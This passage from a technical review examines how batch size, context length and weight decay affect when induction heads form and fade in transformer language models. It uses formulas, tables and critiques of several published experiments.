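Adding model size to the regression did not improve the predictions. The exponent for model size was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. This interval is wide enough that the number of updates could fall by almost half or rise by 85% between the smallest model, with 50 million parameters, and the largest, with 6.9 billion.

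The models cover about two orders of magnitude in size and between three and four in tokens per update. The paper's stated range is wider, at more than three orders of magnitude in model size and five in tokens per update.

Other Pythia experiments suggest that model size matters among small models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* chose a period for each model that ended once its induction score was fairly stable. The period ended at about update 2,000 for the model with 14 million parameters, 1,200 for 31 million, 1,000 for 70 million and 800 for 160 million. All four used the same batch size and context length. These points mark the end of the rise in induction score, so a steeper rise in larger models could explain part of the difference.

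### Diminishing returns

The runs with three seeds show that the benefit of larger batches and longer contexts shrinks. Aoyama and colleagues list the average results without units, but read as base-10 logarithms of updates they reproduce the exponents fitted to them, −0.47 for batch size and −0.59 for context length. Converted to updates, they are:

| Batch size | Context | Updates, three-seed average | Updates, formula | Tokens, three-seed average |
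|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 sequences cut the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 70%. Quadrupling the batch size from 128 to 512 cut it by only 16%, compared with the 40% the formula predicts. Doubling the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut it by 11%, compared with a predicted 35%.

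The standard deviation between seeds was only 2 to 16%, but the emergence points are less precise than that suggests. Between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 million tokens. With 128 sequences per batch, that is one checkpoint every 763 updates, so the emergence point of 970 updates is an interpolation between the checkpoints at 763 and 1,526.

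### The critical batch size

The theory of the critical batch size predicts diminishing returns from larger batches. According to this theory, which Aoyama and colleagues take from McCandlish and colleagues (2018) and later work, a larger batch helps by reducing the noise in the gradient. Once the noise is small, adding more sequences barely improves an update.

For plain SGD, let $g$ be the average gradient, $H$ the Hessian and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the gradients of single sequences. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on average by about

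$$-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\left(g^\top H g + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right).$$

With the best learning rate for each batch size, the progress per update is proportional to $1/(1+B_{\text{crit}}/B)$, so the number of updates needed is

$$n = n_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{g^\top H g}.$$

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates. Doubling the batch almost halves the number of updates when the batch is well below this size, but barely reduces it when the batch is well above.

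The derivation doesn't strictly apply on the plateau, because it holds only if the loss curves upwards along the gradient, and near a saddle the loss can curve downwards. Aoyama and colleagues also kept the learning rate fixed. The curve is still a useful description of how the benefit levels off.

### A heuristic for Adam

Adam suggests a different curve. The argument below is a heuristic, and nobody has tested it on induction heads. Gradient noise, which falls as $1/\sqrt B$, shortens Adam's average step. For a weight whose gradient averages $g$ and varies between single sequences with standard deviation $s$, the number of updates needed to leave the plateau is then

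$$n \propto \sqrt{1+\frac{B_{\text{noise}}}{B}}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{s^2}{g^2}.$$

While noise dominates, $n$ falls as $B^{-0.5}$, and the exponent approaches 0 once the batch is much larger than $B_{\text{noise}}$. A single exponent fitted across both ranges should lie in between, as −0.37 and −0.47 do. Noise does not change SGD's average step, so under SGD the exponent should be close to 0 at every batch size. The published list of training settings omits the optimiser, but the learning rate and weight decay are typical of AdamW.

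Here are both curves, drawn through the three-seed averages for batch sizes of 16 and 512 at a context of 1,024 tokens:

| Batch size | Three-seed average | Published formula | Critical-batch curve | Adam heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not repeated | 4,700 | 10,600 | 6,300 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 128 | 970 | 1,300 | 1,050 | 1,260 |
| 512 | 810 | 780 | 810 | 810 |

The critical-batch curve, with a critical batch size of about 54 sequences (55,000 tokens), comes closest at a batch size of 128. But the checkpoints there are too far apart to rule out any of the three predictions. The curves differ most at a batch size of 4, so repeating that run with several seeds and closer checkpoints would be the most informative test.

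If the benefit of larger batches does level off, that would help explain why the formula puts the start of the rise in Pythia as early as update 390. Pythia's batches contain 2.1 million tokens, far beyond the range in which larger batches clearly helped. For a context of 1,024 tokens, the critical-batch curve never falls below about 735 updates, which is closer to when the rise was observed in Pythia.

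### Steepness, final strength and loss

Batch size had no significant effect on how steeply the prefix-matching score rose per update ($\rho = 0.29$, $p = 0.49$). With only eight models, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. If the slope per update is the same across batch sizes, the slope per token is much gentler for large batches.

Models trained with larger batches had lower prefix-matching scores at the end of training. Aoyama and colleagues describe these models' induction heads as weaker, but the heads had far fewer updates in which to develop. With 512 sequences per batch, about 1,100 updates remained after the heads emerged, and the learning rate was already falling. With 4 sequences, more than 200,000 updates remained. Comparing the heads after the same number of updates since emergence, at the same learning rate, would show whether batch size itself weakens them.

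Here too, whether the model appears to have learned the task depends on the score. At a batch size of 512, it appeared not to have learned it when judged by its accuracy on repeated sequences. But the average rank of the correct token improved abruptly in the same run, so the model had learned to favour that token without yet ranking it first.

The final validation loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 sequences and higher on either side. Aoyama and colleagues measured it on 64-token passages for every model, so that models trained with long contexts had no advantage. Above 64 sequences, the induction head emerged after slightly fewer updates, but the loss was higher because the fixed budget of 1 billion tokens allowed too few updates overall. The results do not show that the timing of the head affected the loss, because batch size changed both.

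### What else changed with batch size

The formula describes one training recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 0.1 and warmup over 1% of the updates. It does not isolate the effect of batch size.

The fixed learning rate probably matters most. Developers often raise Adam's learning rate in proportion to $\sqrt B$. If the number of updates at emergence is inversely proportional to the learning rate, this scaling would change the exponent from −0.37 to −0.87. Going from 16 to 512 sequences would then increase the number of tokens at emergence by about 60%, instead of multiplying it by nine. In the noise-dominated case of the heuristic, the exponent would be exactly −1, and heads would emerge after the same number of tokens at any batch size. Two laboratories could therefore measure very different effects of batch size if only one of them adjusts the learning rate.

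With a context of 1,024 tokens, warmup also varied, from about 2,441 updates at a batch size of 4 to 19 updates at 512. It delayed the small-batch run more, while the cosine decay slowed the large-batch run. Measuring training time in accumulated learning rate instead of updates changes the exponent between these two batch sizes only from −0.37 to about −0.34.

This correction accounts only for the amount of training, not for warmup's effect on stability. Qu and Liu's model needed warmup at a similar learning rate, but the run with 512 sequences formed an induction head after only 19 warmup updates, so a very short warmup can be enough.

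The schedule distorts the effect of context length more. With batches of 16 sequences of 64 tokens, warmup lasted about 9,800 updates, more than half of the 15,600 updates before induction heads were predicted to form. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, it lasted 610 updates. Correcting for this difference changes the exponent for context length from −0.62 to about −0.53 over the range from 64 to 1,024 tokens.

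A cleaner experiment would use the same number of warmup updates at every batch size, hold the learning rate constant after warmup, and try several learning rates for each batch size. It could then compare batch sizes both at the same learning rate and at the best learning rate for each.

### Why a longer context can help or hurt

According to the formula, longer contexts make induction heads emerge after fewer updates. On associative recall, Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite, with the number of updates growing as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Muşat and colleagues proved that the number of updates grows with the square of the number of pairs in their three-number model. These results are compatible because a longer context changes different things in the two kinds of training.

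In associative recall, each sequence ends with one question, and only its answer counts towards the loss. Zucchet and colleagues used 32 sequences per update, so the model learned from 32 answers each time, however long the context was. Adding pairs only increased the number of wrong positions the model could attend to. The proof by Muşat and colleagues isolates the same difficulty. Its loss counts only the final answer, and it uses the exact average gradient, so extra tokens cannot reduce noise.

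A language model makes a prediction at every position. Doubling the context doubles the number of predictions per update, and it also makes repeated patterns more common. Aoyama and colleagues measured this in their web text:

| Context | Tokens that had occurred earlier in the passage | Share of those followed by the same token as before | Repeated pairs per update with 16 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
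| 64 | 17% | 7% | about 12 |
| 1,024 | 46% | 14% | about 1,030 |

The last column is an estimate based on the two average shares. A context 16 times as long provides roughly 83 times as many repeated pairs, which are the examples on which an induction head lowers the loss.

This may explain why context length has a larger exponent than batch size. If the number of updates is inversely proportional to the number of repeated pairs per update raised to the power 0.37, the longer context should need about 5.1 times fewer updates, compared with 5.6 times fewer according to the formula.

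Raising the share of passages with repeated pairs did not significantly change the emergence point ($\rho = -0.64$, $p = 0.12$), which counts against this explanation. However, the trend was in the expected direction. Halving the number of repeated pairs should delay the head by only about 29%, and a delay that small would be easy to miss with only seven models.

Language models should also find it harder to locate the right token in longer contexts, and this should affect them once the other benefits have levelled off. In a further series with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the head emerged later at the longest contexts. They are not sure that this reversal is systematic, and suggest that the formula may hold only for contexts too short to show it. Applying the formula to the much longer contexts of current models would therefore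 be risky.

Two simple experiments could test this explanation. If a language model is trained with loss on only the last token of each passage, longer contexts should delay the induction head. If each associative recall sequence contains many queries, adding pairs and queries together should delay the head less than adding pairs alone.

### Is there a critical number of tokens?

When models share a batch size, their induction heads can appear to form after a fixed number of tokens, though the number of updates may be what matters. Aoyama and Wilcox encountered this problem in a study of human reading. As a language model trains, its word probabilities at first get better at predicting how long people take to read each word, then stop improving or get worse. Earlier work on Pythia had put this turning point at about 2 billion tokens for every model size. All the Pythia models use the same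 batch size, so the turning point could equally have come after a fixed number of updates.

Aoyama and Wilcox trained further models with different batch sizes. The turning point moved, but in three of the four sets of reading data it stayed close to the time when induction heads and attention to grammatical structure emerged. They concluded that the emergence point depends on the number of updates as well as tokens, but they did not fit a formula. Their timings are rough because they had early checkpoints only at each doubling of the token count.

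In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, researchers masked a random 95% of the sequences between updates 1,400 and 1,500 while training the 14-million-parameter Pythia. This left about 51 of the usual 1,024 sequences per update. The induction head kept developing, and the researchers interpreted this as evidence for a critical number of tokens. The paper describes the increase in the induction score only as non-trivial.

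The result fits that conclusion poorly. If progress depended only on tokens, 100 masked updates should produce as much progress as five normal ones. The equivalent would be 100 normal updates if progress depended only on the number of updates, and about 33 with the exponent of −0.37. A non-trivial increase is easier to explain if progress depends at least partly on the number of updates.

In this model the score rose from about update 1,200 to 2,000, so the head was already forming when the masking began. This limits what the masking can show about emergence. Batch size had no clear effect on the steepness of the rise in the experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, so continued growth with a smaller batch is not surprising.

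How the researchers averaged the remaining gradients also matters. Dividing their sum by 51 would keep the average gradient at its normal size but make it noisier. Dividing by 1,024 would make it 20 times smaller, and Adam's steps would shrink until its running averages adjusted. Some of the slowdown would then come from the smaller steps rather than the missing data.

A test of whether a critical number of tokens exists would have to apply the masking from the first update until the head emerged, and average the remaining gradients over 51 sequences. If the head needs a fixed number of tokens, it should take 20 times as many updates as usual to emerge. The formula predicts about three times as many updates, and therefore only 15% of the usual number of unmasked tokens.

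## Weight decay

Induction heads can form without weight decay or with a decay of 0.1, the usual setting for language models. No published experiment appears to have varied weight decay while tracking an induction head, so it is unknown whether decay makes the head form earlier or later. There is better evidence about its effect after that point. On some tasks, models learn to answer from the context and later lose that ability, and a moderate penalty on the weights can prevent this.

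### Runs with and without decay

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only models with Adam in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, and their settings list no weight decay. Induction heads formed in the second layer. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01 for its toy model of an induction head. Aoyama and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 in all their runs.

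The highest weight decay, 1.0, was used to train a two-layer, attention-only toy model, which learned to continue a random block of six letters repeated four times. Its weights suggest that the first layer shifts each letter forward by one position so that the second layer can match it. This is weaker evidence of an induction head than a prefix-matching score. The model could also do some of the copying by position alone, because every block has six letters.

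The strength of decay also depends on the learning rate. If all these runs applied decay as AdamW does, a weight without a gradient would shrink as follows at the peak rate:

| Model | Learning rate | Weight decay | Updates to halve | Updates in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, images and labels | 0.00001 | none | never | over 600,000 |
| Toy induction model | 0.001 | 0.01 | 69,000 | 100,000 |
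| Two-layer language models | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 14,000 | 1,900 to 244,000 |
| Toy model, repeated letters | 0.001 | 1.0 | 690 | 10,000 |

Larger models can probably form induction heads under strong decay too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, validation loss was lowest with a decay between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, while a decay of 10 could raise the loss substantially. They did not score attention heads, but a model without induction heads would be unlikely to have the lowest loss.

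### What could change the timing

In some runs, the head forms before decay has had time to shrink the weights much. For Aoyama and colleagues' run with 512 sequences per batch, the formula predicts emergence at about 780 updates. By then, decay alone would have shrunk the weights by less than 4%, so removing it would probably have changed little. With 16 sequences of 64 tokens, emergence comes at about 15,600 updates. Decay alone would by then have shrunk the weights by about 40%, allowing for the lower learning rate during warmup, which takes up the first 9,800 updates. An effect on timing should be easier to find in such slow runs.

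Researchers have done detailed sweeps of weight decay for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to handle new ones. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) found that transformers learning modular addition needed a decay of about 0.016 to grok in the available training time, and that they also failed if the decay was too high. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained 1,890 small transformers with full-batch SGD, each with a different combination of learning rate and decay. Over part of that range, the learning rate needed for grokking was inversely proportional to the decay, so the product of the two determined whether a transformer grokked.

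These thresholds should not be applied to induction heads. Before grokking, the network already fits its training data, and decay helps move it to a different solution. In language-model training, an induction head lowers the training loss directly, so the gradient pushes the model towards forming one even without decay.

Decay could still affect the timing through memorisation. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a one-layer transformer that has to label an item. It can copy the label from a matching item in the context or memorise the label in its feed-forward layers. Each token contains both an item and its label, so the model needs no previous-token head. Early in training, a simplified version follows

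$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of matching, $w$ is the strength of copying and $N$ is the number of items in the context. The factor $c_1$ is the average error that memorisation has not yet removed, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on memorisation.

$c_1$ falls from about 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 once the feed-forward layers give a typical training item a 95% probability of the correct label, and matching then develops ten times more slowly. Decay on the feed-forward weights would slow memorisation and could therefore make matching appear sooner. Decay on the attention weights would directly oppose the growth of $\beta$ and $w$. Applying the same decay to both could make matching appear sooner or later.

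### How decay could block the escape

The single-layer model from "Why the loss stalls before an induction head forms" can illustrate the effect of decay on attention. Its output weight $w$ and attention score $a$ leave the plateau at a rate $\kappa = 1/(T\sqrt d)$. An L2 penalty that shrinks both at a rate $\mu$ changes the early equations to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \kappa(1+a)-\mu w, \qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\kappa w-\mu a.$$

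Adding them gives

$$\frac{d(w+a)}{dt} = \kappa + (\kappa-\mu)(w+a).$$

Weight decay lowers the growth rate from $\kappa$ to $\kappa-\mu$. If $\mu$ is greater than $\kappa$, the sum levels off at $\kappa/(\mu-\kappa)$.

This approximation makes decay look more harmful than it is, because attention grows exponentially with the score. With that growth included, the equations are $dw/dt=\kappa e^a-\mu w$ and $da/dt=\kappa we^a-\mu a$. The model can only get stuck where both are zero, which requires $a=w^2$ and

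$$\frac{\mu}{\kappa} = \frac{e^{w^2}}{w}.$$

The right-hand side is never below $\sqrt{2e}$, or about 2.33. With weaker decay the model always escapes, but it takes longer. For a context of 512 and a dimension of 64, solving the equations numerically gives:

| Decay rate $\mu$ | Relative to $\kappa$ | Length of the plateau (units of time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,100 |
| 0.00024 | 1 | 7,400 |
| 0.00049 | 2 | 17,500 |
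| Above 0.00057 | Above 2.33 | Never ends |

Doubling the context length halves the decay needed to block the escape. These numbers are only illustrative, because the penalty here acts on the attention score itself. In a real head, weight decay acts on the query and key weights that produce the score.

AdamW behaves differently because it rescales the gradient but not the decay. If the gradient has no noise, each gradient step moves a weight of size $x$ by about $\eta$, and decay shrinks it by $\eta\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is now the weight decay setting. These changes balance at $x=1/\lambda$, which is 10 for a decay of 0.1. Decay then limits how large the weight can become but cannot hold it near zero.

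Noise removes much of this protection. If the loss curves downwards with strength $c$ and the gradient noise has size $\nu$, the average change in a small weight is about

$$\eta\left(\frac{c}{\nu}-\lambda\right)x.$$

In the earlier example with $c=1/4{,}096$, weak noise of $\nu=1/4{,}096$ gives a ratio $c/\nu$ of 1, so a decay of 0.1 slows the growth by 10%. With noise ten times stronger, the same decay cancels the growth. Quadrupling the batch size doubles the ratio. If this simple model is right, decay should delay induction heads most when batches are small.

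### Attention matrices of lower rank

Decay may also limit what a head can match. The rank of the product of a head's query and key matrices is the number of independent directions in which the head can compare tokens. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed that decay on the two matrices lowers the rank of their product.

An example with two numbers shows why. If $p=ab$, the smallest value of $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is $|p|$, reached when $a$ and $b$ are equal in magnitude. Penalising the squares of the factors therefore amounts to penalising the absolute value of their product. The slope of a penalty on $p^2$ would shrink as $p$ approached zero, but the slope of a penalty on $|p|$ stays the same size, so it can eliminate a weak connection.

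For matrices, the corresponding penalty is the sum of the product's singular values. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, an L2 penalty on the factors approaches this penalty exponentially fast if the weights stay bounded. The L2 penalty can therefore start pushing the product towards low rank well before training converges.

In their simplest example, a two-layer linear network, a penalty of $\lambda$ reduces a direction's strength from its target $s$ to $s-\lambda$, or to zero if $\lambda$ is at least $s$. With target strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a penalty of 0.5 leaves 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If a single matrix replaced the product of the two layers' matrices, every direction would shrink by the same factor and none would disappear.

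They also trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with AdamW on associative recall, a task that an induction head can solve. As they increased weight decay on the attention layers, the rank of both the query–key product and the value–output product fell. They did not track prefix matching, so the experiment does not show whether weight decay delayed the induction head's formation.

The effect of ordinary decay on rank is less certain in language models. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a decay of 0.1 noticeably reduced the rank in 125-million-parameter models, compared with no decay. Han and colleagues found that the same decay left the attention matrices of a model with about a billion parameters close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of its query–key product but hardly changed that of its value–output product. The two results for a decay of 0.1 may both be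 right, because the models differ in size and training.

A lower query–key rank could impair an induction head, which has to tell many tokens apart. In the simplified models, perfect matching uses a multiple of the identity matrix, which has full rank. A head with fewer directions would confuse more tokens. If rare tokens depend on weaker directions, weight decay would impair matching on those tokens first, and the head might still work well on common ones. A previous-token head mainly compares positions, which may take fewer directions. No published work appears to have measured how an induction head's rank relates to its prefix-matching score.

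Some decay on attention improved the model as a whole. In the 125-million-parameter experiments, with a decay of 0.25 on the feed-forward layers, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25. Feed-forward decay had a larger effect, reducing perplexity from 12.00 to 11.63 when it was raised from 0 to 0.25 with no decay on attention.

### When in-context learning fades

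A study that measures only when an ability appears can miss its later loss. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for up to 50 million updates on a task that the models could solve in two ways. Each sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label instead.

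Two tests distinguished these strategies. In the first, the researchers gave characters new labels of 0 or 1, which the model could only learn from the context. In the second, the context contained no image of the character in question, so the model had to rely on its weights.

In-context learning appeared first and later disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved and the training loss continued to fall. Earlier work with the same settings missed this because it stopped after 500,000 updates. The result held for models of different depths and for inputs derived from a language model's token embeddings. Using more characters, or making some moderately more common than others, delayed the fading but did not prevent it.

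An L2 penalty worked better. As the penalty increased, in-context learning faded more slowly, until it no longer faded within the training time. In some of these runs, in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests that copying from the context needs smaller weights overall than memorising thousands of labels. Penalties above 0.0001 over-regularised the model. In-context learning faded again, and in-weights learning never developed.

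This penalty is not equivalent to AdamW's decay. The researchers used Adam and added the squared weights, multiplied by the penalty strength $c$, to the loss, so Adam also rescaled the penalty's gradient. While that gradient is small compared with the gradient of the task, the effect is like an AdamW decay of about

$$\frac{2c}{\sqrt v}.$$

For $c=0.0001$, this is 0.02 if a weight's typical gradient $\sqrt v$ is 0.01, and 0.2 if the gradient is 0.001. The penalty therefore becomes stronger late in training, when gradients are smaller and in-context learning would otherwise fade. AdamW's decay would not strengthen like this, so it might not preserve in-context learning as well.

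The researchers also applied the penalty to one part of the model at a time:

| Weights penalised | In-context learning |
|---|---|
| Attention layers | Still faded |
| Feed-forward layers | Faded less |
| Image encoder | Faded less |

They explain the fading as competition between the circuits for in-context and in-weights learning for space in the vectors that pass through the network. Feed-forward layers are a likely place to store memorised labels, so applying weight decay to them weakens the in-weights circuit. Wider models, which have more space, also lost in-context learning more slowly. When models were trained on data that allowed only one strategy, greater width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, which supports the explanation.

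Nguyen and Reddy found a compatible result in their one-layer model, where in-context learning faded when they penalised the attention head more heavily than the feed-forward layers. Memorisation eventually removes most of the error, and the remaining gradient on attention is then too weak to offset the decay. This cannot explain every case, because in-context learning also faded in the 2023 experiments with no penalty.

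### Cooperation between the two strategies

In a 2025 follow-up, Singh and colleagues reproduced the fading in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, so competition from memories stored in feed-forward layers cannot be the only cause. They also found that the model's final strategy was only partly memorisation. The model remembered which label belonged to a character but gave that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

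To tell the strategies apart, they swapped the two labels in the context. A model that copies from the context then gives the new label, while one that relies on the remembered association gives the old one. Copying dominated early in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which the remembered association dominated.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this transition, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Without the previous-token signal, the second-layer heads attended to the remembered label instead of the label next to a matching image. When the researchers used the final second-layer weights in earlier checkpoints, in-context learning still rose and fell as it had originally. The loss of in-context learning therefore came from changes in the first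 layer.

The two strategies share the second-layer heads, so they help each other as well as compete. In this model, in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the slower strategy developed alongside it. This complicates the case for using weight decay to suppress memorisation, because doing so early might also delay in-context learning. The researchers kept in-context learning without regularisation by making the query image identical to its match in the context.

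Language models may be less likely to lose in-context learning. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) predicts that it fades only if it becomes less accurate than in-weights learning. In text, the context often contains names and facts that the weights could not have stored. In one of the paper's synthetic tasks, where every example in the context was relevant, in-context learning was still present after millions of updates.

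Individual induction heads can still weaken during language-model training. Xu compared each head's attention to the correct position with the amount expected from uniform attention. In OLMoE, the two heads that were strongest when induction heads formed fell from 165 and 156 times that amount to 3 and 1 times by the end of training. Other heads became induction heads later, so a falling score for one head does not mean that the model has lost the ability to do induction. Xu did not vary weight decay, so its role in this turnover is unknown.

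### Decay during part of training

The timing of decay can matter as much as its strength. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, tested this on a task that requires combining rules. Each of eight symbols stands for a fixed rearrangement of 16 keys. The model sees one key and two symbols, and has to apply the two rearrangements in order. It trains on 45 of the 64 possible pairs of symbols and is tested on the other 19, so memorising the training pairs does not help on the test.

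Ali trained two-layer transformers with AdamW for 20,000 updates. All the schedules with decay had the same total, counted as decay strength times the number of updates:

| Updates with decay | Decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% |
| 0–5,000 | 0.004 | 15% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.004 | 93% |
| 15,000–20,000 | 0.004 | 74% |
| 0–20,000 | 0.001 | 91% |

Moving the first period by only 400 updates, to 400–5,400, raised the accuracy from 15% to 93%. According to Ali, this is because decay has no effect until memorisation and rule learning begin to separate, which in theory happens after about 200 to 500 updates. But the original period of 0–5,000 also includes at least 4,500 updates after that point. Moving the period also adds decay after update 5,000, so the experiment cannot show whether the beginning or the end of the period matters. Such a sharp boundary also needs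 replication, because each setting was tested with only three or four random seeds.

A separate comparison included SGD with momentum, again with three seeds:

| Optimiser | Decay in the first quarter | Decay in the second quarter | Constant decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 12% | 94% | 77% |
| SGD with momentum | 32% | 99% | 52% |

Decay in the second quarter worked best under both optimisers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the learning rate also differed (0.003 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD). If Ali applied decay by the same rule in both cases, 5,000 updates of decay alone would shrink the weights by about 6% under AdamW and 86% under SGD.

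The pattern did not hold for all other tasks. On modular addition, models grokked after about 700 updates with constant decay, and after about 3,500 with decay only in the middle of training. On a language-like task with commands such as "jump twice", the models never produced a complete correct answer under any schedule.

Little of this applies directly to induction heads. Ali's model sees each of its 720 training examples about 3,600 times, so it can memorise them, and decay helps it to learn the rules instead. A language model sees most text only once or a few times, and the induction head improves its predictions on that text. Ali also measured accuracy, not prefix matching. The design would still be useful for studying induction heads, because applying decay only before the emergence point would test its effect on formation. Applying it only afterwards would show whether it preserves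 or weakens the head.
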